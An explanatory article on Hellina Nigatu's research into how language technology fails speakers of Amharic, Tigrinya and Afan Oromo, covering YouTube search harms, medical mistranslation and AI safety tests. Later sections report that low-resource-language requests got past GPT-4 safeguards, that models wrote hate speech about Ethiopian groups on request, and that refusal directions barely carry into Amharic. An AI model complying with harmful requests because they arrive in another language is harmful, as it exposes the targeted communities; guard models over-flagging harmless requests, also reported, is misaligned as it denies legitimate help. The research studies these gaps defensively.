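# Hellina Hailu Nigatu on language model evaluation and safety outside English

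## What does Nigatu argue about testing language models outside English?

Hellina Hailu Nigatu is an Ethiopian computer scientist who studies how language technology works, and fails, for speakers of Amharic, Tigrinya, Afan Oromo and other languages with little digital text. Her research combines natural language processing (NLP) with the study of how people use computers. She earned her first degree at Addis Ababa University and a master's at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Her homepage describes her as a PhD candidate at Berkeley, but the latest news there is about a 2025 conference, so she may have finished since. In summer 2024 she was a visiting student at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. She has also taught a course on ethical NLP in Addis Ababa and spoken at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, about the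 online experiences of people who speak these languages.

According to MBZUAI's *Study on the paradox of 'low-resource' languages wins Outstanding Paper Award* (2024), Nigatu came to the subject by trying out language models in Amharic, her native language, and in Tigrinya. The models sometimes produced toxic output and sometimes did not cover the languages at all. She has since argued that researchers measure progress and harm by what works in English, so speakers of other languages get tools with failures nobody has tested for.

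### How scarce text weakens training and testing

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, mostly copied from the web. The model predicts the next piece of each passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely next time. Developers then train it further on sample answers and human ratings to produce a chatbot that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Researchers evaluate models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and comparing the scores.

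Languages differ enormously in how much text they have online. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the African NLP network Masakhane, examined FineWeb-2, a widely used collection of over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and French for about 7%, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%. A model can make up some of the shortfall by carrying over patterns from other languages, but the quality of the text is also a problem. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a review of how language models handle non-English content, found that languages with less text online often have worse text as well, mislabeled or unlike the way people speak. The worst cases are disproportionately languages in non-Latin scripts.

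Small test sets also make it hard to tell which model is better. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), a study of models for Amharic and Tigrinya, tested question answering with 299 questions in Amharic and 86 in Tigrinya. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points in either direction for Amharic and about 11 for Tigrinya. Two models could therefore score several points apart in Tigrinya and be equally good. Better tests need people who can write and check them, and the body of research is small. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025) based its survey of fifteen years of work on just over 50 studies.

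The three Ethiopian languages closest to Nigatu's work are widely spoken. The speaker counts below come from *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on Somali web text that also compares the languages of the Horn of Africa. The last column shows how Azime and colleagues categorized each language when they assessed which African languages safety researchers could now include in a benchmark. They considered available text, model performance, number of speakers and national AI policy. "Ready" means that a safety test is feasible in the language. It does not indicate whether models behave safely in it.

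| Language | Speakers | Script | Family | Readiness for safety tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | 57 million | Ge'ez | Semitic | Fully ready |
| Afan Oromo | 37 million | Latin | Cushitic | Mostly ready (West Central Oromo) |
| Tigrinya | 9 million | Ge'ez | Semitic | Emerging |

### The steps of her argument

In an interview for TRT World's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* (2025), Nigatu said that the field's measure of progress and its research agenda are "based on what works for Western languages". If developers compete on English scores, a new model can count as an advance before anyone has tried it in Tigrinya. She also said that African languages are usually left out, and that systems perform poorly even on those that developers include.

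Nigatu and Talat's short workshop paper, *A Capabilities Approach to Studying Bias and Harm in Language Technologies* (2024), describes a field that has moved from ignoring most languages to "blindly adopting what we make for English". Researchers have measured the harms of English systems and reduced some of them, but when developers extend a system to another language, the harms may carry over without the remedies. Their example is a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which harmful requests in low-resourced languages got past safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-4 that were effective in English.

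Translation is one way this can happen. Azime and colleagues note that developers tend to start with machine-translated data, for both building and testing, when they want to make a system safe in a new language. In languages where machine translation is poor, the safety tests are poor too and can miss problems.

Even a perfect translation of an English test would miss forms of bias that English does not have, a point Nigatu made to TRT World. Grammatical gender is one example. Amharic has a masculine and a feminine "you", and the verb changes to match, so a system that translates "you are hired" from English must choose whether to address a man or a woman. There is no reason for an English benchmark to test that choice. In *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs for Low-Resourced African Languages*, Oppong, Nigatu and Okolo (2025) compared Amharic with Twi, a Ghanaian language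 without grammatical gender, by testing models on translation, sentence completion and image generation. They chose these two languages because they expected bias to vary with grammar as well as with culture and religion.

Nigatu said in the interview that "who is doing the research" affects whether anyone thinks to write such tests, as does how far speakers have a part in what others do for their language. Nigatu and Talat add that academic research is largely Western and has a tradition of "parachute" studies, in which outsiders arrive, take what they need and leave. They want evaluators to ask a community which of the harms it already faces no one is measuring. Their framework for this comes from the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which judges well-being by what people are able to do.

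This last step is plausible, but it has the least evidence behind it. Someone who cannot read Amharic will not notice an insult in Amharic, but Nigatu and Talat's paper contains no experiment testing whether teams with native speakers find more failures in practice, or how many more. The claim about safeguards is more convincing because anyone can test it by sending a model the same request in two languages.

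### What "low-resource" means, and what it leaves out

NLP researchers apply the term "low-resource" to most of the world's languages. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) examine what researchers mean by it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

They searched the leading computational linguistics venues and two speech-processing conferences for papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, and found 868. About 65% dealt with languages, 27% used the term for tasks or subject areas with little labeled data, and 12% used it for simulated scarcity, where researchers discard part of a large dataset to test how well a method works with less data (a paper could fall into more than one category). They then drew a random sample of 150 of the papers on languages, published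 between 2017 and 2023. They read each one and noted how it defined the term, which languages it studied and what other difficulties it reported.

Some of the 150 papers define the term, some cite an older definition, and some only list difficulties, from which Nigatu and colleagues had to infer a definition. The usual criterion is data, but papers differ on which kind. The most common complaint, at 39.8%, is a lack of labeled data, meaning text that people have annotated for a task. A lack of online text accounts for 6.9% and a lack of digitized text for 1.7%. One team picked languages with around 10,000 verses of text or fewer. Another pointed out that amounts of data do not compare well across languages. Inuktitut, for example, builds long words out of many parts, so even a large collection contains many words that occur only once or a few times.

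Nigatu and colleagues sorted their findings into four aspects. The socio-political aspect covers money, history and whether schools, media and government use the language. They use "resources" to mean people (native speakers, linguists and NLP researchers) and access (devices and an online presence). "Artifacts" are what these people produce, including grammars, datasets and software. Agency, which is part of the other three aspects, is the say speakers have in what is built for them.

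The aspects affect one another, as they have in Kenya. After independence, the country made English the language of formal sectors and Kiswahili the national language, so most digital text in Kenya is in those two languages. Younger members of the community that speaks Numma-guhooni, an endangered Kenyan language, now mostly learn and speak Kiswahili. With few speakers left, few potential researchers know the language, so datasets and tools are unlikely to be built. The 2010 constitution shifted toward preserving native languages, but funding fell short. Someone who sees only the missing dataset will propose collecting data, which may not be what the language most needs.

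Respecting a community's agency can even reduce the amount of data. One team in the sample recorded 24 hours of speech in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, and the final collection came to 3.46 hours. The project lost most of its value if measured in hours, but it went as it should by the community's own standards.

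The title comes from the Greek philosopher Zeno. Achilles races a tortoise that has a head start. Whenever he reaches the point where the tortoise was, it has moved a little further on, so it seems he can never catch it. Nigatu and her co-authors acknowledge that in reality he does, but they use the paradox as an analogy. English and a few other languages are the tortoise, and researchers make every other language follow the same path toward a goal that keeps moving. On this reading, a language's resources can improve every year and the language can still count as behind. Because nobody has defined "low-resource", there is also no way to tell when a language stops being so.

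Cherokee and Kalaallisut show the problem with using a single label. A well-known 2020 ranking by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts languages by available data, puts them in the same class. About 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak Cherokee, and children generally no longer learn it, but it has good digital support, including several kinds of tools and some speech processing. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland and the language of instruction in its schools, yet it has fewer digital tools than Cherokee. More text and better software would address a gap for Kalaallisut. For Cherokee, the same investment would increase the amount of data while the number of speakers kept falling. A researcher who tracked only data would record progress in both cases.

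The authors propose naming the specific shortage, with terms such as "expert-constrained" for a language with few linguists or researchers, "low-web resource" for one with little text online and "politically-disadvantaged" for one that political forces keep out of media and government. They concede that this is a lot to ask of a paper that covers a hundred languages, but they still expect a clear statement of what is missing. There is some tension with Nigatu's remark to MBZUAI that communities should define how others view their languages, since the suggested terms also come from researchers. She also holds that the design of systems excludes these languages and that nothing innate makes them low-resource. The form "low-resourced", which she often uses, fits that view better than "low-resource".

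The study gives good evidence that researchers use the term without a settled meaning. Its evidence on consequences is weaker, since it does not show that the vagueness has slowed work on any particular language. The authors also say their sample was too small to trace how usage changed over time.

### What has changed since 2023

In an earlier paper, *The Less the Merrier?* (2023), Nigatu, Tonja and Kalita examined which languages the popular multilingual models supported. They found that community-centered models did better for low-resourced languages on tasks such as generating text and picking out names.

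Research on African languages has grown quickly. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* cites a count of more than 800 publications on these languages between 2019 and 2024, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The 20 most-studied languages, out of more than 2,300, account for a large share of the publications.

Models have also improved, and on a fixed set of tasks the gap between English and African languages has narrowed. Azime and colleagues compare models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Google's Gemma 2, in its version with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 across the African languages. Its successor Gemma 3, at the same size, scored 79.5 and 52.6, which cut the gap from 37 points to 27. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 81.0 and 67.0. Newer models have since replaced all three. The flat English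 scores may only mean that these tasks no longer register improvement in English. The African-language average includes Amharic and Oromo but not Tigrinya.

Tests with local content are also starting to appear. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about stories from across Ethiopia, with about 12% of the material from Tigray and 11% from Oromia. The questions are in Amharic, so a model can do well on the Tigrayan and Oromo stories without being able to read Tigrinya or Afan Oromo.

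## What harms do Amharic and Tigrinya speakers meet online?

Nigatu's most detailed evidence of harm comes from video platforms rather than chatbots. Many people use YouTube and TikTok as search engines to find lectures, sermons and health advice. The platforms' software has to interpret a language to match queries with videos and to detect videos that break the rules. Nigatu has studied what happens when the software does this badly in Amharic and Tigrinya.

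### Sexual videos in ordinary Amharic searches

In *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content* (2024), Nigatu and Inioluwa Deborah Raji combined interviews with data from YouTube. They studied sexual videos that violate YouTube's policies, a category the platform moderates heavily, so a missing rule would not explain any failures they found.

Nigatu interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women aged 18 to 30, twelve in Ethiopia, two in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates. They relied on YouTube, but most complained about searching it in Amharic. People often type Amharic in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, and one woman accepted whatever autocomplete offered even when she would have spelled the words differently. All but one of the women got results in languages such as Spanish, Russian, Hindi or Turkish, especially when they typed in Ge'ez script.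 One woman was about to pray one morning when she searched for a religious song and got sexual content instead, and her words became the paper's title. Others came across sexual videos while looking for Amharic films or music.

Nigatu and Raji collected search results from December 2022 to April 2023 to see what YouTube returned to a user with no viewing history. They started with the most common YouTube searches in Ethiopia and with queries adapted from earlier audits of search engines. For example, they changed "Black women" to "Habesha women," after a common name for speakers of Semitic languages in Ethiopia and Eritrea. They stayed signed out, cleared the browser's data before each query, and took the top 50 results for each query in Ethiopia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 9,313 results in all. Nigatu, the only one of the two who speaks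 Amharic, opened the videos and labeled them.

Of the 31 queries in Latin script, 19 returned sexual videos, with between 2 and 10 in the top 50 results, and "Doctor" returned the most. Of the 31 queries in Ge'ez script, 17 returned sexual videos, with between 1 and 12 in the top 50, and the name of a children's show returned the most.

The researchers then opened each of the sexual videos and recorded what YouTube recommended next, which gave them another 3,336 videos. In all five countries, some of the recommendations were also sexual. For a video from one verified channel, every recommendation was another sexual video from the same channel. A few recommended videos showed sexual violence, including one in which a migrant worker had used a hidden camera to record her employer abusing her. Others were far milder, such as animals mating in a zoo or scenes cut from films, so the totals combine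 videos of very different severity.

The videos came from 131 channels. YouTube had verified 34 of them, but those 34 were not necessarily all Amharic channels. Of the 30 channels that turned up in searches, 25 posted only Ethiopian content in Amharic, compared with 53 of the 110 that turned up in recommendations (some channels turned up both ways). Among the Amharic channels, Nigatu and Raji found uploaders who exploited the weak moderation of Amharic.

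They also read 406 comments on three popular videos from a single channel. About 7% of the comments disclosed a location, roughly half of them in the Middle East, and some commenters appeared to be migrant domestic workers. One commenter claimed to be 16, and another described a real medical condition and asked for advice. Only about 5% of the comments objected to the content.

YouTube had told two of the women that a video they reported was gone. Others never heard back, and one learned that YouTube did not consider the video she reported harmful. Two said they had lost hope after reporting videos repeatedly. To see fewer unwanted videos, one woman scrolled past them as fast as she could, because she believed that even hovering over one would bring more of the same. Another kept separate Google accounts for religion, education and entertainment, so that nothing disturbing would appear while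 she was watching a sermon or a lecture.

### How much the YouTube study proves

The study is good evidence that ordinary Amharic searches could lead to sexual videos in early 2023. It does not measure how often they did, and Nigatu and Raji make no claim about prevalence. When they found a violating video, they added its harmless tags to their list of queries. This is a sensible way to find more such videos, but it means 17 out of 31 can't be taken as the rate for Ethiopian searches in general.

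The paper also does not compare Amharic and Tigrinya with English or any other language. This leaves a gap in Nigatu's wider argument that speakers of low-resourced languages get worse protection, because English searches have had the same problem. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Google returned pornography for "black girls." A comparison would need matching queries in each language, run at the same time. The closest evidence in the paper is a 2021 study by McCrosky and colleagues of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It concluded that non-English speakers fared worst, but they are a very large and mixed group.

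The interviewees were all women who had a degree or were studying for one. Women who read little English might well have a harder time, since they have fewer alternatives when an Amharic search fails, but the study cannot show this.

YouTube says it enforces its rules consistently across the world. In a 2023 transparency report, Google stated that only 9 or 10 of every 10,000 views on YouTube went to violating content. That average reveals very little about a language with a small share of views. If Amharic videos received one in every thousand views and 5% of those views went to violating content, about fifty times the overall rate, violating Amharic videos would still account for only half a view in every 10,000.

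The report's staffing figures are no more help, because they don't show how many Amharic moderators YouTube had, if any. Nigatu and Raji calculated from them that 89.2% of YouTube's human moderators worked in English, and that only 363 people, or 2.1%, worked in a language other than English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German or Italian. But Google published the figures to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, and the table covers only the official languages of EU member states, which do not include Amharic. The figures are also three years old.

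Nigatu and Raji cite reporting and research that connect failures of moderation to violence in Myanmar, Nigeria and Ethiopia, a graver harm than unwanted sexual videos. They did not design their study to test that connection, but five of the fifteen women described hateful videos, including songs that openly called for violence, and the comments contained ethnic slurs. Earlier research on moderating Amharic dealt mostly with political hate speech on Twitter.

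### Health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya

A search can also do harm by returning nothing useful. In 2019 Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd used the term "data void" for a search topic with little or no reliable information, a gap that people with bad intentions can easily fill. In *Into the Void* (2025), Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues studied health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya and proposed the term "data horizon" for the boundary at which results start to become less relevant and reliable.

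The team chose 35 health conditions, giving priority to those most common in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Native speakers wrote 219 queries in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya about prevention, symptoms, treatment and cures, including variants for different spellings and names. The top 10 YouTube results for each query came to 1,560 different videos from 728 channels. If every query returned ten results, the average video appeared about three times. Some repetition is natural when several queries are versions of the same question, but it may also reflect a small supply of videos. TikTok's research tool accepts only keywords, so the team searched there for the names of the conditions and collected 397 videos from October to December 2024.

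They used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to see what the titles and descriptions were about. Food and natural remedies were prominent in both languages, with words such as "ginger" and "rosemary" on TikTok. Religious terms were also common, particularly in Amharic on TikTok. On YouTube, a search for anxiety medication returned a prayer video, more than an hour and a half long and with 1.8 million views, which does not answer a question about medication. The researchers do not dismiss religious support for mental health, and one religious creator in the sample told viewers that the advice was "not opposing seeking medical help."

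The researchers assessed the quality of the most viewed videos in each category, 40 from YouTube and 10 from TikTok. They checked how current each video was, whether it was based on facts and cited sources, who had made it and why. Only two of the 50 cited any sources. Many of the creators were individual medical professionals or said they were, but neither platform had verified any of them as a health source. The researchers could confirm the credentials of only five doctors, by following links to other sites. YouTube's verification program for individual health professionals did not cover Ethiopia or Eritrea. Hospitals and other organizations there could apply, but approval could take months to appear on the site.

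Viewers could therefore have trouble telling a careful Ethiopian doctor from a fraud. One of the five doctors warned that impostors were using the doctor's picture and channel name to take money for medicine they falsely promised to send.

Many results were unrelated to the query. The researchers identified five situations in which this happened and traced them to three causes: search system failures, creators who spread unproven remedies with or without meaning to mislead, and deliberate manipulation.

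| Situation | Example | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language borrows the English name of a disease | A search for HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, returned videos about computer viruses | Search system |
| Two conditions have similar names | Amharic searches for anemia (*dem manes*) returned videos about blood pressure (*dem bezat*) | Search system |
| The condition is taboo | Amharic searches for a syphilis cure returned videos in Arabic and English | Search system, perhaps with little local content to find |
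| The disease is serious or chronic | A search for a breast cancer cure returned videos about a fruit that kills cancer in minutes | Creators of unproven remedies |
| A creator uses popular but unrelated terms | A search for meningitis returned a video about curing the evil eye | Deliberate manipulation |

Tigrinya speakers sometimes got results in Amharic, for instance when they asked how to prevent HIV. Even a correct video in Amharic does not help someone who does not understand the language.

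The examples are convincing. A search system that handles Amharic poorly could easily confuse two names that both begin with the word for blood. But the paper does not report how often each cause occurred, so a platform could not use it to decide which one to fix first. Only one person rated each video, so agreement between raters could not be measured. The ratings also cover credentials and sources more than medical accuracy, and a doctor who cites nothing may still give sound advice. Nobody measured whether viewers followed the videos' advice.

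The idea of a data horizon is less settled than the findings behind it. Nigatu and colleagues place it before active manipulation begins, yet they list active manipulation among its causes. They expect it to be useful as a warning, because researchers could look for the conditions that produce it, such as scarce content and no way to verify creators, before anyone exploits them. But they worked out those conditions from the same searches they use to illustrate them. To test the idea properly, researchers could predict where search results will fail in another field, such as law, and then run the searches.

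### Why the failures happen

In 2024 Nigatu and Talat wrote an essay, *Exploitation All the Way Down*, for a coalition on data and AI governance at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting. In the subtitle, they call exploitation "the Root Cause of Bad Online Experiences" for users of the Majority World, meaning the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America and Indigenous peoples, who make up most of humanity.

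Racine (2024) described such exploitation in *Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a chapter for the same coalition, writing that large platforms collect personal data in these regions and train AI on it without proper compensation. Companies also outsource data labeling and content moderation there, often for low pay and in traumatic conditions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), a study with a union of African data workers, adds that opaque outsourcing and corporate secrecy make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

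One less accusatory explanation is that the market is small. According to African Feminism's *Wider Lenses*, 21% of Ethiopia's 135 million people have internet access and 7.5%, or about 10 million, have a social media presence. A company that earns little from them has little reason to hire Amharic moderators. Another explanation is that software with few labeled Amharic examples to learn from will miss things it would catch in English, however hard the company tries.

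*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) is the best evidence for weighing these accounts. It draws on interviews with 22 people who build language tools or systems for detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Thirteen were academics, and four worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. None of the four languages is Ethiopian, although Arabic is Semitic, like Amharic and Tigrinya.

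The interviewees agreed that data is scarce but did not think more of it would be enough. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces for a model to process, usually chooses the pieces according to which strings of letters are frequent. This works well for English but often splits words in the wrong places in Quechua, where one long word can carry the meaning of a whole English phrase. A Quechua linguist reported much better results from a tokenizer built on the language's grammar. Language detection also failed on posts that mix two languages, as many people do online. The models that interviewees named, such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are several years old, so some of these problems may have eased.

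Social media companies also cause some of the scarcity. Platforms hold enormous numbers of posts in these languages, but Meta, X and Reddit have cut back outside access to them. A practitioner at a large social media company attributed this caution about sharing data to the race to build language models after ChatGPT. Because platforms can still use their own posts, scarce data is a weaker excuse for them than for outside researchers.

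The market explanation has strong support. A participant who had worked at a large technology company recalled that its safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from outside the Global South. Shahid and colleagues also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Companies also neglect Tamil and Swahili, which have many millions of speakers, so the neglect seems to depend on how much money a company makes from a language's speakers.

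The interviews also contain some direct evidence of exploitation. The Quechua linguist said that when their group approached Google, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. Small firms said large companies wanted their datasets and tools for free. These accounts are few and come from only one side.

On this evidence, weak financial incentives and tools designed around English explain the failures most directly. Exploitation of workers and users is a serious charge, but it is incomplete as a root cause, because a company could pay its moderators in Nairobi well and still employ nobody who reads Tigrinya. The charge is stronger when it concerns data, because a platform that profits from people's posts while withholding those posts from local researchers makes its own failures harder to find and fix. Estimating how much of the problem exploitation explains would require figures on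 revenue and moderation spending by language.

Restricted access to platform data also limits what anyone can learn about these harms. *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin, 2026), the editorial for a special issue of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, reports that 11 of the 59 submissions dealt with content moderation. The issue included none of the 11, whose main weakness was limited access to platform data. In 2024 TikTok offered its research tool only to researchers in the United States and Europe, according to Shahid and colleagues. Nigatu's team used that tool for the health study, which a team based entirely in Addis Ababa could not have done.

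## Do translation and safety tests in Ethiopian languages support her argument?

Anyone can test Google Translate by entering a sentence and asking a speaker of the language to check the result, whereas outsiders need a platform's data to study its moderation. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested it this way with medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. Doctors sometimes use the tool when they have no interpreter, and a patient who cannot read the English original is unlikely to notice a mistake.

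### Errors in medical translation

For each language, the team chose 250 sentences of general health information from the World Health Organization's website and 250 from discharge notes at a Boston hospital, and translated them with Google Translate. A native speaker judged whether each translation preserved the meaning and rated the clinical risk of any error, from insignificant to life-threatening. A doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

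About 47% of the translated discharge sentences and 39% of the general health sentences did not preserve the original meaning. These figures probably overstate how often Google Translate fails in ordinary use, because the team chose sentences to get a wide variety of errors. They translated candidate sentences into Amharic or Tigrinya and back into English, and deliberately included some that came back badly changed. They also considered the number of medical terms in each sentence.

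They sorted the errors into six types:

| Error type | English | What the translation meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical terms and procedures | antivenom | anti-nutrients |
| Omission | strict non-weight bearing | strict weight bearing |
| Words with several senses | masses (lumps) | collection |
| Word order and tense | you required a transfusion | you will require a transfusion |
| Figurative language | wean down this medication | cut off breasts |
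| Units | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

Even the error in units could do harm. The original instruction was to alert the doctor about a weight change of more than 5 pounds. A patient who followed the translation would wait until the change exceeded 5 kilograms, or about 11 pounds, which is more than twice the original threshold.

Medical terms accounted for most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. In one discharge note, a patient whose infection has improved with intravenous antibiotics is going home with antibiotics to take by mouth. Google Translate consistently rendered "antibiotics" in Tigrinya as ጸረ-ነፍሳት, which means "insecticide". The team rated this error life-threatening. A patient who took the translation literally could swallow poison, but it seems more likely that the patient would be alarmed or confused and not take the antibiotics, in which case the infection could return.

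Unlike the YouTube study, a pilot compared languages directly. The team used Google Translate to translate 50 randomly chosen discharge sentences into five languages. In Arabic, 96% of the translations had no errors or only clinically insignificant ones, compared with 80% in Hindi. Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya each had some life-threatening errors. The sample was small and different people rated each language, but this is direct evidence that the same tool can be fairly safe for one group of patients and dangerous for another.

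### Why two remedies fell short

Hospitals cannot retrain Google Translate, so Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways of changing its input. In one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reworded the English more plainly. In the other, Google Translate translated the English into Arabic and then the Arabic into Amharic or Tigrinya. Arabic is related to both languages and has far more data.

Both remedies helped when the English was ambiguous. Google Translate had turned a sentence about a disease "progressing" into one about a disease improving. Arabic uses different words for the two senses, and the translation from Arabic was correct. Rewording the English to say 2.27 kilograms instead of 5 pounds fixed the weight example.

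Neither remedy can supply a word that the translation system lacks. Even if the English and the Arabic both refer clearly to antibiotics, the last step still uses a system that produces "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Rewording also introduced new errors. Llama reworded "stump" as the remaining part of the patient's hand, although the original did not specify which limb the patient had lost. The researchers also warn that a remedy can make a wrong translation more dangerous by making it read clearly.

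They conclude that remedies such as rewording and translating through an intermediate language do not work when the underlying translation is poor. This is slightly harsher than their results, since both methods increased the share of error-free translations and reduced life-threatening errors. In discharge notes, high-risk errors fell by 3.6 percentage points in Amharic with rewording and by 6.8 points in Tigrinya with Arabic as the intermediate language. But some life-threatening errors remained in those notes in both languages, and a doctor who reads neither language could not tell which sentences contained them.

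The study does not compare Google Translate with the realistic alternatives. Where there is no interpreter, the patient may otherwise get an English note they cannot understand, and a translation that is right about half the time could be better or worse than that. The results also date from 2025. The team tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few sentences and found that its Amharic was poor and included some nonexistent words, but newer language models may translate better.

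### How a spelling rule can raise a score

Errors like these are easy to miss in an automatic score. BLEU, a standard score for translation software, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words and short sequences of words exactly match a human translation. Exact matching works poorly for Amharic because several characters in the Ge'ez script now sound the same in the language, and people's spelling varies. The word for "eye", for example, can be spelled ዓይን or አይን. If the human translator wrote one and the software produced the other, BLEU counts a mismatch, even though an Amharic reader would see the same word.

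Many researchers deal with this through homophone normalization, which replaces characters that share a sound with a single character before a model is trained. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Against Implicit Standards*, object that a model trained this way cannot handle the other spellings. The rule is also wrong for other languages in the same script. In Tigrinya, the characters in "eye" still stand for different sounds, and አይን is not a word. In Ge'ez, the old language that Ethiopian and Eritrean churches still use, ሰረገ means "to hold a wedding" and ሠረገ means "to get inside".

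Earlier work on Amharic found that normalizing the training data raised the score by about 3 points. In the new tests, the benefit mostly disappeared. An Amharic model that the team trained from scratch fell from 12.3 to 9.3 with normalized data, while an existing multilingual model that they trained further rose only from 19.1 to 19.7. The team instead proposes leaving the training data alone and normalizing both the output and the human translation when calculating the score. This raised the BLEU scores of three Amharic models by between 0.2 and 1.0 points without changing what the models could read or write. The small gain also suggests that spelling explains only a small part of their low scores.

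Nigatu and colleagues argue too that normalizing Amharic damages models that researchers later adapt to Tigrinya or Ge'ez. Their evidence for this is mixed. The models they trained from scratch did worse in Tigrinya after normalized Amharic training, but for the existing multilingual model it made almost no difference in Tigrinya, and in Ge'ez the normalized versions scored about a point higher. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance. The case against normalization is stronger on the loss of spellings than on the scores. (Training data can have other faults that a score would not show, and Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, examine one of them, the representation of gender.)

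### Can language models recognize harm in these languages?

Nigatu is not an author of any of the safety tests of language models below, although some of her co-authors worked on them.

*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and several open models could detect hate speech in comments on TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures. The test used 1,000 comments in each of Amharic, Tigrinya, Afan Oromo and English. Half were hateful, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

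In the three Ethiopian languages, no model did much better than guessing. The highest accuracy was 53.9%, while accuracy in English ranged from 66.4% to 90.5%. GPT-4o was right 87.8% of the time in English and 50.4% in Amharic. It scored only 53.6% on comments that mixed English with an Ethiopian language.

A high F1 score can be misleading. F1 combines the share of hateful comments that a model catches with the share of its hate labels that are correct. Mistral-7B had the best F1 score in Amharic, 67%, but the reported figures imply that it labeled about 986 of the 1,000 comments as hateful. A platform that used it to moderate comments would remove almost all of them. Some rows in the results table are identical for different models, which looks like a copying error, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any one figure.

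The team asked five models to write hateful content about Ethiopian groups, and all five did. The requests were in English, so this is not evidence that safeguards are weaker in Amharic. It does mean that the same models could produce hate speech aimed at Ethiopians while failing to detect it in Ethiopian languages. In a follow-up, *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026) identify gaps in Ethiopia's AI policy on linguistic justice and safeguards.

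More recent models do better at a related task. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test in English and ten African languages, including Amharic and Oromo. They had xAI's Grok 3 write scenarios set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labeled the requests, and reviewers corrected Google's translations of them. Each language has about 1,000 test requests.

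Developers often put a guard model in front of a chatbot to flag harmful requests. Nearly half of the guard models in the study had F1 scores of about 53% or lower in the African languages, which is close to guessing. Some, such as Llama Guard, tended to miss harmful requests, while others flagged too many harmless ones. Most general-purpose models from the large companies did much better. So did AfriqueQwen3.5, an open model adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6% with only 9 billion parameters.

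Models did much worse at identifying which of ten kinds of harm a request involved. The best scores were just under 60%. One African-adapted model scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the categories rather than the language.

Azime and colleagues also trained guard models with 270 million parameters, which performed about as well as some much larger ones. The training and test requests were both generated by Grok in much the same way, which probably inflated the models' scores. Still, these results and those of AfriqueQwen3.5 suggest that detection in African languages can improve without very large models.

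### Do small open models refuse in Amharic?

A model has to decline a harmful request as well as recognize it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of open models that are small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters). They wanted to find out whether the effects of safety training, which developers do mostly in English, carry over to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful questions from an English benchmark, each in a literal translation and in a version that native speakers adapted to local culture.

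While a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over safe English prompts. The difference, *r*, is a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones, and earlier research connects it with refusal. They calculated the same difference in Amharic, *a*, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

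retained share = (*a* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*) × 100%

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. A share of 100% would mean that harmful Amharic prompts move the model as far in the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A share of zero means they do not move it in that direction at all, and a negative share means they move it the opposite way.

For literal Amharic translations, the share was 2.1% in Mistral, −1.2% in Qwen2.5 and −7.4% in Llama. Every other combination of model and language was also below 10%, except Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The culturally adapted Amharic questions gave similar results, so on this measure the language mattered more than the local content.

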